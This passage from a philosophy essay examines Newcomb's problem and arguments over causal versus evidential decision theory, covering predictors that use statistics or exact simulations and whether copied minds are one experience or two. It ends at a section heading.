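Elga's proof applies to every theory that scores an act by supposing that the agent does it, working out how probable everything then is, and averaging the payoffs with those probabilities. EDT does this with ordinary conditional probabilities, and the versions of CDT do it with counterfactuals or something similar. The proof requires only that the results of supposing an act are genuine probabilities and that the supposed act has a probability of 1. They can be written like this:

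| Probability, supposing that she | D and H | D, not H | H, not D | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises her hand | *a* | *x* | *b* | *c* |
| keeps it down | *y* | *e* | *d* | *f* |

Each letter is a number from 0 to 1, and each row adds up to 1. The proof also needs this premise:

> **Premise:** *x* = 0 and *y* = 0.

If D is true and H is false, the past did not lead to a raised hand, so adding that she raises it produces a contradiction. This is the combination *x* belongs to. The combination *y* belongs to, in which D and H are both true and she keeps her hand down, is also contradictory. The premise is that contradictory combinations of law, past and act have zero probability before she supposes an act, and still have zero probability when she supposes one.

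The rest is short, and Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, restates it in much the same way. Raising her hand is better in Bet 1 only if

*k*(*a* + *x*) > *k*(*d* + *f*), and so, as *x* = 0, *a* > *d* + *f*.

Keeping it down is better in Bet 2 only if

*m*(*a* + *b*) < *m*(*y* + *d*) + *t*, and so, as *y* = 0, *a* + *b* − *d* < *t*/*m*.

The two-boxer wants this verdict for all positive values of *m* and *t*, however small *t* is in comparison with *m*. So *a* + *b* − *d* cannot be above zero, which means that *a* ≤ *d* − *b*. Putting the two results together gives

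*d* + *f* < *a* ≤ *d* − *b*, and so *f* + *b* < 0.

But *f* and *b* are probabilities, so they can't add up to less than zero. No way of supposing an act gives both verdicts.

For example, suppose the agent gives D a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.5, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that if D is false, she could do either act without any difference in the past or the laws.

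| Way of supposing | Act | D and H | D, not H | H, not D | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small miracle | raise | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Small miracle | keep down | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Different past | raise | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Different past | keep down | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If acting otherwise would have taken a small miracle, H has a probability of 0.5 whichever act the agent supposes, so she keeps her hand down in Bet 2, as the two-boxer wants. But her chance of winning Bet 1 is then 0.45 if she raises her hand and 0.55 if she keeps it down, so under CDT she bets against a theory she is 90% sure of. If acting otherwise would have taken a different past, her chance of winning Bet 1 is 0.9 if she raises her hand and 0.1 if she keeps it down, so she raises it, as she should. But H then has a probability of 0.95 if she raises her hand in Bet 2 and 0.05 if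 she doesn't, so she raises it there too, which amounts to one-boxing.

Elga also proves, adapting an argument by Toby Solomon, that one can't hold both D and H fixed. If supposing an act never changed the probability of H, *a* + *b* would equal *d*. If it never changed the probability of D, *a* and *e* would both equal the probability of D. Since *d* + *e* + *f* = 1, 2*a* + *b* + *f* would also equal 1, so the probability of D would be at most one half, but the agent thinks D is more likely than not.

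### Beliefs that change during deliberation

Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but denies that the agent still has the same beliefs in both problems by the time she acts. Deliberation can change how likely she thinks she is to perform each act. If there is a predictor, this also changes what she thinks the predictor did.

In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that she would go. She is 75% sure that it predicted she would stay, so staying is worth $7.50 to her and going is worth $3.75. As she settles on staying, she becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it predicted that she would stay, and she can collect $5 by going to Secaucus. Going is $5 better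 whatever the predictor did. As she rides the bus to Secaucus, she becomes sure that the $20 isn't in her account.

She starts with the same beliefs in both problems, but she makes a different choice in each and so ends up with different beliefs. The beliefs she has by the time she reaches Secaucus would no longer support staying in the first problem. Fusco says the same can happen in Elga's problems. The agent may become confident in Bet 1 that she will raise her hand, and in Bet 2 that she will keep it down. Then *a* stands for a different number in each inequality, so the two can't be combined.

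Fusco argues that if she faces both bets at once and settles them with a single act, the prizes add up and she no longer has a Newcomb problem, unless *t* is greater than *k*. If *k* is $2,000 and *t* is $1,000, she can raise her hand, give up the $1,000, and be almost sure of the $2,000. If *k* is only $100, she should keep her hand down. CDT does not commit her in advance to either act when neither is better in every column.

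This explains how one agent could make both choices, but it doesn't justify the choice in Bet 1. Suppose she has become certain that she will raise her hand and is still 90% sure of D, so she has a 0.9 chance of winning. If keeping her hand down would have involved a miracle, D would then have been false and she would have been sure to win, so the change in her beliefs has made the wrong act look even better.

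Fusco therefore also needs a way of supposing an act that leaves the probability of D unchanged, and uses the rule that supposing an act doesn't change the probability of anything the agent takes to be causally independent of it. But the rule applies to H as well, and Elga proved that if *x* and *y* are zero, as Fusco grants, no set of beliefs on which D is more likely than not allows the probabilities of both D and H to stay fixed. The proof considers only one set of beliefs at a time, so it applies at every stage of deliberation. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different and argues that the agent can decide what to do without knowing. That may be true of a woman choosing between Hoboken and Secaucus, but in Bet 1 which act is better depends on the answer.

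### Holding one thing fixed at a time

Elga also mentions the possibility of letting the way of supposing vary with the decision, so that the agent holds the laws fixed in Bet 1 and the past fixed in Bet 2. McNamara develops a theory of this kind. He starts by observing that what people hold fixed depends on the question they are discussing. Suppose somebody turns down a bet on heads, and a truly random coin then lands heads. Most people agree that she would have won if she had accepted. They are holding fixed how the coin landed, even though it landed after she declined. In Frank's debate, people hold the laws fixed because the debate is about the laws.

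McNamara thinks a version of CDT built on this idea gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's bets. In the bet on the past, he agrees that Suzie should take the bet she is sure to win. He still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. As Elga foresaw, it is hard to say in general which question settles what to hold fixed. If the agent faces Bet 1 and Bet 2 at once, the laws and the past both affect her prize, and she can't hold both fixed.

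J. Dmitri Gallow (2023) also wants to hold each of them fixed, but with a single theory of counterfactuals. His theory uses causal models, which are equations for how some facts depend on others. Suppose an agent can bet that a violation of the actual laws occurs. Let B be 1 if she takes the bet and 0 if she doesn't, let M be 1 if there is a violation and 0 if there isn't, and let W be 1 if she wins and 0 if she doesn't. The equation is W = B × M. In fact B and M are both 0. To find out what would have happened if she had bet, we set B to 1 and keep M at 0. W is then 0, so she would have lost. A similar model shows that she would have lost a bet that the initial conditions of the universe were different.

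It seems to follow that if she had bet, the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same, which is impossible. Gallow blocks this step by requiring that the variables in a model can take any combination of values. B, M and a variable for the initial conditions can't, so no model may contain all three. The theory supports "the laws would have held" and "the initial conditions would have been the same" separately, but not their conjunction. This avoids Elga's proof, which assumes that supposing an act results in ordinary probabilities, where two claims that are each certain are also certain together.

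One of Schwarz's eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* concerns combined bets. If an agent should accept a bet that the laws hold and a bet that the initial conditions are as she thinks, surely she should accept one bet that combines them. But no model can represent the combined bet, so Gallow's theory gives no verdict on it. In a comment on the post, Gallow replied that good bets don't always combine into a good one. It can be worth betting that a coin won't land heads, and worth betting that it won't land tails, but not that it will do neither. That is a fair point, but a theory can explain that the combined coin bet is bad because it is bound to lose, whereas Gallow's theory can't assess the combined bet about laws and initial conditions.

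Schwarz also objects that a vaguer description of the laws brings the impossible combination back. Suppose the laws contain a number that is either 0 or 1, and is actually 1. With 1, the initial conditions lead to a certain historical event, and later to the agent declining to bet that it never happened. With 0, the same initial conditions lead to a history without the event, in which she does bet. A model can hold fixed the initial conditions and the fact that the number is 0 or 1, without fixing which. Such a model implies that if she had bet, she would have won. Gallow conceded that a simplification in his paper had caused the problem and pointed to a stricter condition in his earlier work. Schwarz finds that condition strange, because it requires a model of this world's causes to be correct in other worlds where the causes may be different.

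### Impossible worlds and futile hopes

Williamson and Sandgren show how CDT could reject the premise that *x* and *y* are zero. Daniel Nolan has argued that "if she had kept her hand down" may be best understood by imagining an impossible world with the same past and laws as ours, where she does something they rule out. The impossibility must not spread to the rest of that world. For example, a world where Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much more like ours than a world where every statement is true.

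With the earlier numbers, both rows of the table would then be 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The agent has a 0.9 chance of winning Bet 1 if she raises her hand, and H has a probability of 0.5 whatever she does in Bet 2. CDT gives both verdicts that Elga wanted.

For people who dislike impossible worlds, Williamson and Sandgren suggest reading a bet on the laws as a bet on the laws of this particular world. If the agent had acted otherwise, some other world with other laws would have been actual, but this world would still have the laws it has.

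Either repair creates a new problem, because CDT now gives weight to outcomes that the agent is certain can't happen. Suppose someone offers a bet that costs $10 if the agent takes it and pays $100 if she doesn't. She can't win, since to collect the $100 she would have to both take the bet and not take it. But if she thinks she has only a 10% chance of taking it, the bet's expected value under CDT is 0.1 × (−$10) + 0.9 × $100 = $89, so she should accept.

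Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, therefore add a step before the calculation and call the result selective causal decision theory. For each act, the agent strikes out any outcome that she knows would involve a violation of the actual laws. She then scales up the probabilities of the remaining states so that they sum to 1 before calculating the causal expected value. In Suzie's case, she strikes out winning $10 with Bet 1 and losing $10 with Bet 2. That leaves a loss of $1 with Bet 1 and a gain of $1 with Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2.

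Sandgren and Williamson deny that this is EDT under another name, although it looks like it. The agent excludes an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, not because her act is evidence against it. Where no outcome would break a law, the theory gives the same result as CDT, so she still takes both boxes when the forecaster is right 99% of the time.

However, the theory no longer recommends two-boxing in Elga's Bet 2. With the same numbers, the agent strikes out "D, not H" when she considers raising her hand and "D and H" when she considers keeping it down. The probability of H is then 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91, in the first case and 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, in the second. If *m* is $1 million and *t* is $1,000, raising her hand is worth about $909,000 and keeping it down about $92,000.

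It is also unclear how sure she has to be that an outcome would break a law. If she has to be certain, a drop from certainty to 99.9999% can reverse the advice. Teddy Seidenfeld made a similar complaint in 1984 about theories that treat infallible predictors as a special case. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring only high confidence, or knowledge, but don't choose among the three.

### Predetermination

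Other causal decision theorists avoid the bad verdicts by denying that the agent in these cases has a decision to make. Joyce argued in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book that whatever Suzie does, she could not have done otherwise, and so could not have done better. He still allowed for some decisions under determinism. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, can compare rain with no rain, and neither settles what she will do. Joyce thinks an agent is finding something out, rather than choosing, only when the prizes depend on facts that fix her act. According to Williamson and Sandgren, Solomon goes further and holds that deliberation requires an agent to reject the possibility of determinism while she decides.

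Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which two deterministic hypotheses each imply that a person takes a certain bet. The bet loses $100 on the first hypothesis and wins $200 on the second. A third hypothesis implies that the person takes the alternative and wins $100. Barbara is practically certain of the first hypothesis and Ian of the second. It seems right to advise Barbara against the bet and Ian to take it, but if neither has a decision to make, there is no advice to give them. This is a strong objection, because Barbara and Ian don't know what they will do and can compare their options as well as anyone else.

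Kment thinks that CDT is wrong about why causes matter. Suppose a person and her neighbour Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of them presses. She is certain that Mary will press later tonight. If she presses first, her act will cause the improvement, but that is no reason to press, because the world will improve anyway. For Kment, causation matters because it determines what an agent should hold fixed, not because she should aim to cause good things. She should hold fixed everything that her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws.

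If all those facts together rule out an act, no possible world contains both the facts and the act. Kment proposes that the agent should evaluate each act by assuming it is compatible with everything her decision doesn't affect. Suppose the ten-line program doesn't know its seed. If one-boxing is compatible with the seed and the rule, the seed is one of the thirteen that lead to one-boxing, so the Predictor's run also returned "one box" and the box is full. If two-boxing is compatible with them, the seed is 4, 9 or 13 and the box is empty. On this view the program should take one box, even though it can't influence its seed.

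Kment holds that an agent should follow EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. Her overall score for each act is an average of the two results, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks it is that her act is determined.

### Two-boxing against an exact rerun

If the Predictor relies on statistics, nothing that the agent knows about the past rules out her taking both boxes when the second is full. CDT with miracles still recommends taking both, as do selective CDT and Fusco's, Gallow's and McNamara's versions. Kment's theory does so only if she is nearly sure that her act isn't determined. With a Predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is better by $979,000 according to EDT, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 according to CDT. If Kment's theory weights EDT's verdict simply by her probability that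 her act is determined, and CDT's by her probability that it isn't, she should take one box once the first probability is above about one in a thousand.

Selective CDT supports one-boxing when the Predictor reruns the agent, provided the agent is certain that it is deterministic, that the Predictor's run started from the agent's own state with the same inputs, and that nothing went wrong in either run. The agent then knows that it could take both boxes and find the million, or take one box and find it empty, only by departing from the rules that govern it. Once it excludes these outcomes, one-boxing is worth $1 million and two-boxing is worth $1,000. Sandgren and Williamson recommend two-boxing when the Predictor is fallible, but their reasoning supports one-boxing here. If the agent must be certain before it excludes an outcome, then even slight doubt about the copying makes two-boxing the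 recommended choice again.

Someone who holds that the past would have been different, rather than the laws, has to say which part of the past. If the seed had been different before the Predictor copied it, the copy and the contents of the box would have been different too, which favours one-boxing. But if large-scale history has to stay the same, including what the Predictor put in the box, then the copy must have been inaccurate, and two-boxing would have paid more. Dorr's preference for small differences in the past points towards the inaccurate copy, even though accurate copying is what makes this Predictor special.

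CDT with miracles recommends two-boxing even against an exact rerun, but it also permits an agent to bet against laws she is almost certain of, and it recommends that Suzie take a bet on which she knows she will lose a dollar. CDT with impossible worlds lets an agent bet sensibly on the laws but still recommends that Suzie take the losing bet, unless it excludes impossible outcomes. If it does exclude them, it also recommends one-boxing against the exact rerun. Gallow can keep two-boxing if his causal models withstand Schwarz's objections, but his theory gives no recommendation when the prizes depend on the laws and the past together.

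Suzie's bet is the most awkward case for two-boxers. She can't affect P, and Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off whether P is true or false, yet almost everyone thinks she should take Bet 2 because she knows how each bet will turn out. An agent facing an exact rerun of itself is in the same position, since it can't affect what is in the box and knows how each choice will turn out. Anyone who would take Bet 2 in Suzie's place but both boxes in the agent's has to explain how the cases differ. They can't say that the agent might take both boxes and still find the million, because it knows that it won't.

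## What counts as running the same mind again

The selective version of CDT, which excludes outcomes the agent knows to be impossible, recommends one-boxing if the Predictor has rerun the agent exactly and two-boxing if the re-run was only approximate. Its recommendation therefore depends on what counts as an exact re-run.

One run is an exact re-run of another if it starts in the same state, follows the same update rule, and receives the same inputs in the same order. The seed of a pseudo-random generator counts as part of the state, and the result of a real coin toss as an input.

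With a seed of 7, a starting leaning of 0 and the inputs 2, −1 and 1, the ten-line program returns "one box". If the leaning starts at −1 instead, it ends at 0 and the program returns "both boxes". If the leaning starts at 0 but the inputs are reversed, the program still returns "one box", because the leaning is only a running total. That isn't an exact re-run, since the leaning goes to 0, then −2, then 1, instead of 1, −1 and 1. Two runs can therefore produce the same choice through different intermediate values, and a Predictor only needs the choice.

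An approximate simulation goes through roughly the same deliberation with some details wrong. Suppose a Predictor copies the program, except that the copy reads each seed as one higher than it is, and reads 15 as 0. On the original inputs, its forecast is wrong for six of the sixteen seeds (3, 4, 8, 9, 12 and 13). A Predictor who never looks at the seed and always forecasts one-boxing is wrong for only three. A slightly faulty copy can therefore predict less accurately than using no copy, at least for an agent whose generator magnifies small differences.

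A Predictor can also forecast without any deliberation taking place, by relying on statistics about similar agents or by using a table that lists the program's choice for each of the sixteen seeds. The table is never wrong, but looking up a row isn't deliberating. Whoever wrote the table, however, probably ran the program sixteen times. Some philosophers suspect that even a complete simulation of a person could go through every step of her thinking and match everything she does without having any experiences. They call such a simulation a zombie.

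### Replicas and statistics

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) calls simulation the predictive process "par excellence". Someone makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's situation, and sees whether it takes the thousand dollars. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Nobody has to make a prediction, because a machine could put the million in the box whenever the replica leaves the thousand behind. The replica could also choose after the agent does, as long as the agent can't influence it.

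The replica does not have to be very reliable either. EDT and CDT disagree if the agent thinks she and the replica will choose alike even slightly more than half the time, so Lewis thought another person in the same position might serve as the replica. He would have taken the thousand dollars however reliable the replica was.

Neal works out how well a Predictor could do with statistics and present-day technology. In his example, 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 5% would take one box, and the other 20% belongs to a group in which 55% would. The groups might depend on birthplace, brain size, or whether people have taken a philosophy course.

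| Share of the population | Large group | Small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take one box | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| Would take both boxes | 76% | 9% | 85% |

If the Predictor forecasts the more common choice in each group, it is correct for 11/15 of the one-boxers (73.3%) and 76/85 of the two-boxers (89.4%). Neal wants the accuracy to be the same for both. The Predictor can achieve this by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large group. It is then correct for (0.139 × 4 + 11)/15 of the one-boxers and (0.861 × 76)/85 of the two-boxers, both 77.0%.

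Some populations are easier to predict. If all the one-boxers belong to one tenth of the population, and 40% of that tenth would take one box, the Predictor can be right about 94.1% of one-boxers and 94.1% of two-boxers.

The hard part is finding out what people in each group would do. Asking them isn't enough, because people often behave differently when the money is real. Neal's Predictor therefore has to deceive people at first. It tells a sample of people that it has an established accuracy of, say, 0.8, perhaps bribes others to pose as satisfied former participants, and records what the sample does. If these records allow an accuracy of only 0.7, it tries again with new people and a more modest claim. It repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it claims, and from then on it can tell participants the truth.

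Neal describes an experiment something like the first stage, in which Shafir and Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their choice. No such program existed, but 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, because the rule came from the same 40 people's answers. The stakes were only about a dollar.

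For very simple choices, similar accuracy is easy to reach. Aaronson wrote a program that asked people to press G or H in any order they liked and guessed each key from patterns in the previous ones. It was regularly right about 70% of the time. Neuroscientists have used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, four or more seconds ahead, with around 60% accuracy.

The accuracy an individual should expect can differ from the Predictor's overall accuracy. Suppose a participant knows that the Predictor uses two groups, that hers contains a fifth of the population, and that the overall accuracy is 70%. If she has no idea how either group tends to choose, Neal calculates that she should be only about 63% sure that the forecast about her is right. If her group instead contained four-fifths of the population, she should be nearly 72% sure. One advantage of sorting people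 by brain volume is that it keeps them ignorant of their group, which avoids this discrepancy.

Neal expects finer categories to improve the forecasts, but only up to a point. Once the Predictor's data include the strengths of individual synapses, no earlier participant is similar enough to guide the forecast, and the data are useless to anyone who doesn't know how synapses produce thoughts. A participant's choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes up, or on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal therefore thinks only a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts could be right 99.99% of the time.

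### Whether the Predictor's method should matter

Neal recommends two-boxing against a Predictor who uses statistics and, in most cases, one-boxing against one who simulates thoughts. The difference is that a simulated participant can't tell that she is simulated, and her choice decides what goes into the box. When the Predictor uses statistics, something in the past that the participant can't influence has affected both the forecast and her choice.

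Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, family ties and reading. The Predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it has seen the library's records or the bowling scores. A participant doesn't know which of these matters, or in which direction. But whichever it is has already affected what's in the box, and she gets $1,000 more by taking both. He thinks that if she would take both boxes under each possible explanation, she should also take both when she doesn't know which is true.

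One-boxers object that only the Predictor's accuracy matters. Neal quotes Ahmed and Price (2012), who defend one-boxing by arguing that it has the better average return. When the Predictor is right 80% of the time, one-boxers get $800,000 on average and two-boxers get $201,000. These averages are the same whether the Predictor used bowling scores or a brain scan.

Neal replies with an impersonal version of the problem. In Toronto, a Predictor puts the million in everybody's box if it finds that most people would take one box, and in nobody's if it finds that most would take both. Participants know that 80% of people would make the same choice, but they don't know which choice. A typical Torontonian should be 80% sure that the majority agrees with her, so her calculation under EDT is the same as before and favours taking one box. Yet every two-boxer in Toronto leaves with $1,000 more than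 every one-boxer.

One-boxers again do better on average if the same thing happens in two cities of equal size, one where most people one-box and one where most people two-box.

| Average winnings | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| City where 80% take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| City where 20% take one box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both cities together | $800,000 | $201,000 |

Two-boxers do better in each city, but one-boxers do better overall, because four-fifths of them live in the city with the full boxes. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't move anyone to the city with the full boxes. A defender of EDT can still say that the participant doesn't know which city she is in, and that her choice is good evidence about it.

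The dispute is then about whether that evidence should count. In an example of Pollock's, the Predictor relies on a gene, and a participant can pay $500 for a genetic test to learn which variant she has. After the test she would take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock and Neal conclude that she should keep her $500 and take both boxes now. Ahmed replies that she faces a different problem after the test, because her choice is no longer evidence of what is in the box, so she may reasonably one-box before the test and two-box after it.

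Neal suggests that in a similar medical case EDT would recommend buying the test, which he finds irrational. But EDT's formula seems to recommend paying to avoid the test, which is stranger. Suppose the Predictor is right 80% of the time, and before choosing, the participant thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. One-boxing without the test is worth $800,000 to her. If she takes the test and then both boxes, her expected payoff is only 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. Under EDT, she should therefore refuse the test even if it is free, and pay up to $299,000 to avoid learning something she can't change.

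Two-boxers have less evidence to cite when the Predictor reruns each agent exactly. Their advantage in the table appears only when we compare people who face the same forecast and choose differently. There are always such people when the Predictor relies on statistics. In the earlier example, everyone in the small group gets the million, and 45% of that group also take the extra thousand. With exact re-runs there are none, because agents with the same state, rule and inputs all make the same choice. A two-boxer then can't name anyone who took both boxes and found the million, and must argue entirely from what would have happened if an agent had departed from its own rules.

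This difference would remain even if no agent ever wondered whether it was the simulation. It also puts the dividing line in a slightly different place from Neal's. With an approximate simulation that is right 99.99% of the time, an occasional two-boxer still gets $1,001,000.

### Whether anyone could copy a person

Aaronson argues that a Predictor who can reliably forecast a person's choice in Newcomb's problem must contain a simulation so detailed that it is another copy of her. She can decide between one box and two on any basis she likes, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. The Predictor must therefore be able to work out anything about her that she could use in deciding. Aaronson calls this prediction problem "you-complete", after the computer science term for a problem whose solution would let one solve every other problem in its class.

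That is plausible for a Predictor who succeeds with everybody, including people who choose in odd ways. But a particular agent may be easier to predict than the argument suggests. On the inputs 2, −1 and 1, the ten-line program takes both boxes only if all three simulated tosses come up −1. As soon as one comes up +1, the Predictor can stop and forecast one-boxing with certainty. This Predictor is never wrong, but for eight of the sixteen seeds it stops after the first toss, having carried out only a third of the deliberation. So a Predictor can sometimes be certain of an agent's choice without an exact re-run, and an agent facing a Predictor who takes shortcuts has less reason to think that it might be the Predictor's run.

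Even an approximate copy of a human being would be extraordinarily difficult to make. Neal's Predictor has to measure the participant's brain and body in great detail, then simulate both her and her surroundings, because what she sees and hears affects what she thinks. It has to seal the rooms so that nothing unexpected gets in. It also has to finish the simulation before she starts to deliberate. In principle, finishing in time is the easiest of these requirements because, as Aaronson points out, a simulator needs only slightly more computing power than the agent it simulates.

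If classical physics were true, a Predictor could measure the agent to any precision without disturbing her. Quantum mechanics rules this out. According to the no-cloning theorem, no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state and leave the original unchanged.

A short calculation shows why. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of the two, which we can write as 0 + 1 if we ignore a constant factor. Suppose a machine could copy both basic states, so that it turned 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a machine acts on each part of a combination separately. The machine would therefore turn 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. But two copies of 0 + 1 would be

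(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11.

The machine never produces 01 or 10, so it hasn't made a copy.

The theorem doesn't settle whether someone could copy a mind. A digital computer is also made of quantum parts, but its designers made sure that the fine details don't affect its bits. If thinking depends only on coarse features of the brain, a Predictor could measure those well enough to copy the mind, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that one could in principle create a conscious being much like the participant, but that it would often choose differently from some participants, because their decisions depend on exactly how strongly or how soon they react to something.

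Aaronson explores the possibility that nobody could copy a brain well enough to predict it. He proposes what he calls the freebit picture, in which some choices depend on microscopic quantum states that go back to the beginning of the universe. Nobody could measure these states without disturbing them or assign reliable probabilities to them. Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't be enough, because a Predictor could still give accurate probabilities for it. Aaronson doesn't claim that the picture is true, and says it would be false if brains are as predictable as computers with random-number generators. He also warns against rejecting copyable minds just because they would create philosophical puzzles. If the picture is right, a Predictor who is almost never wrong about human beings can't exist, but one who uses statistics can.

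None of these obstacles exists for a digital agent. Its whole state is a string of bits that computers can copy without error, and the Predictor can copy its surroundings the same way if they are artificial too. Neal notes that a Predictor could run the duplicate on a faster computer and know the choice before the original enters its simulated room. A camera pointed at the outside world would prevent this, because it would add inputs the Predictor couldn't know in advance. Neal doesn't consider this the standard Newcomb problem, which is about human beings, and thinks the right choice for an artificial intelligence might be different.

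### One mind or two

An agent can be the Predictor's simulation only if that simulation is conscious. Neal assumes that it is, because he accepts functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is how its states interact, regardless of what it is made of. On this view, a detailed simulation of a conscious person is conscious too. If the simulation were not conscious, a participant who knew that she was conscious would know that she was the original. Neal thinks she should then take both boxes, as she would if the Predictor used statistics instead of a simulation.

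This knowledge doesn't help her if the re-run is exact. The zombie goes through the same steps, so it also concludes that it is conscious, that it must be the original, and that it should take both boxes. The Predictor therefore leaves the box empty. The participant is right about which run she is and gets $1,000. A two-boxer will say that by then she couldn't have got more.

Suppose the Predictor's run is conscious and goes through exactly the same states as the original. Are there two experiences or one? Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls the two possible answers Duplication and Unification. Under Duplication, two brains in identical states have two experiences that are exactly alike, while under Unification they have a single experience with two physical bases. The same two answers apply to two computers running the same program from the same initial conditions.

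Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, making a second copy of a brain in agony would add no pain, so pain would be no reason not to make the copy. An infinite universe would probably contain every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody in it could cause or prevent any pain.

He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. In a large enough universe, some observers measure the background radiation in space at 3.1 kelvin, although the true value is about 2.7. We trust our own reading because far more observers get the right one. If identical experiences counted only once, that majority would disappear, because there are presumably as many possible ways of experiencing one reading as the other. This argument depends on an enormous universe, whereas the one about copying a brain in agony applies even to a second computer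 in the same laboratory.

The only defender of Unification that Bostrom found was Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains on an operating table, with the same sensory inputs. Surgeons swap one small part at a time until all the matter has changed places. The person who started on the left doesn't seem to move at any step, yet she ends up on the right, so Zuboff concludes that she was on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience at every stage, and that it doesn't matter whether we say the brains have moved or exchanged their matter.

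Duplication raises the question of when one mind becomes two. Bostrom imagines a computer with thick copper wires that runs a conscious program. Somebody slides a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, then moves the two halves apart. He argues that the second mind begins when the insulation goes in. Before that, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would have flowed through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs whatever the other half did.

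Neal considers a computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors. If two computers running the same agent make two conscious beings, does this one computer also make two? If the two computers make only one, would a barely visible difference in the colours of one simulated room make a second? Neal leaves these questions open and asks whether the answers matter.

Bostrom's test answers the first question. If the machine brings the paired results together after each operation, the two halves can never diverge, and there is one mind. If it runs the whole computation on two isolated circuits and compares them only at the end, there are two. The Predictor's run and the original are fully separate, since a different input to one would not affect the other, so by this test they are two minds if they are minds at all.

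A Predictor might also encrypt its run. In the ten-line program, suppose it adds 1 to every seed (so that 15 becomes 0), changes the generator's constant from 3 to 15, and adjusts the rule for reading the coin. The original's seeds 7, 6, 1 and 8 become 8, 7, 2 and 9. The tosses and the choice come out the same, although no seed matches the original's at the same step. Lewis would count this run as a replica, since he allowed replicas that correspond to the agent only through a complicated translation. With strong encryption, only someone with the key could find out what the agent was thinking. A functionalist still has good reason to say that the run is thinking, because each state depends on the one before in the same pattern. On that view, an agent can't rule out being the Predictor's run just because nobody could read the run's thoughts.

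Repeated runs make the difference between the two views clearer. If the Predictor checks its forecast by running the agent a second time, Duplication implies three experiences of deliberating, two in the Predictor's runs and one in the original's. An agent then has a reason to care how many times the Predictor ran it. Under Unification, the extra run adds no experience. Aaronson asks whether trillions of simulated copies of one person would each have their own awareness, or whether there would be a single awareness that experiences far more.

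The number of experiences may not be a whole number. Bostrom considers a computer whose components usually work correctly but can fail, and supposes that on one run they all happen to work. He thinks it would be arbitrary to pick a level of reliability at which experience begins, so he suggests that such a run might contain, say, 0.85 of an experience, which would feel no different from a whole one. If he is right, an agent might have to consider the reliability of the Predictor's hardware as well as the number of runs.

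Under Duplication, "Which run am I?" has a true answer, but the agent can't find it by thinking harder or consulting its memories, because both are the same in the other run. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recommends reasoning from the fact that somebody with all of one's memories exists, and ignoring the fact that this person is oneself. He mostly sets aside universes likely to contain two observers with exactly the same memories. An exact re-run guarantees two such observers, and neither can work out which one it is from the fact that somebody with these memories exists.

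Under Unification, there is no fact about which run the agent is in while it deliberates, so it has nothing to find out. Bostrom thinks Unification also implies that a brain produces no new experience while it goes through a series of states that another brain has already been through. If the Predictor ran the agent yesterday, the original's deliberation today would add no experience. New experience would begin only when the original opened the box, because the Predictor's run ended with the choice.

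## Not knowing whether one is the original or the predictor's run

If the Predictor's run and the original each have their own experience of deliberating, an agent in front of two boxes is one of the two and has to choose without knowing which. Some writers think this ignorance changes what CDT recommends. Their argument goes like this:

1. The Predictor makes its forecast by running the agent's own mind.
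2. The Predictor's run has the same experiences as the original until it has chosen.
3. So an agent can't tell, while it deliberates, which of the two it is.
4. If it is the Predictor's run, its choice causes the Predictor to fill the second box or leave it empty.
5. So an agent that cares how much the original gets has a causal reason to take one box, and CDT can recommend one-boxing.

The Predictor's run chooses first, then the Predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and then the original chooses. The agent doesn't know whether it is making the first choice or the second. The argument therefore doesn't need backward causation, and it doesn't treat the choice as mere evidence of what is in the box.

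### Where the argument came from

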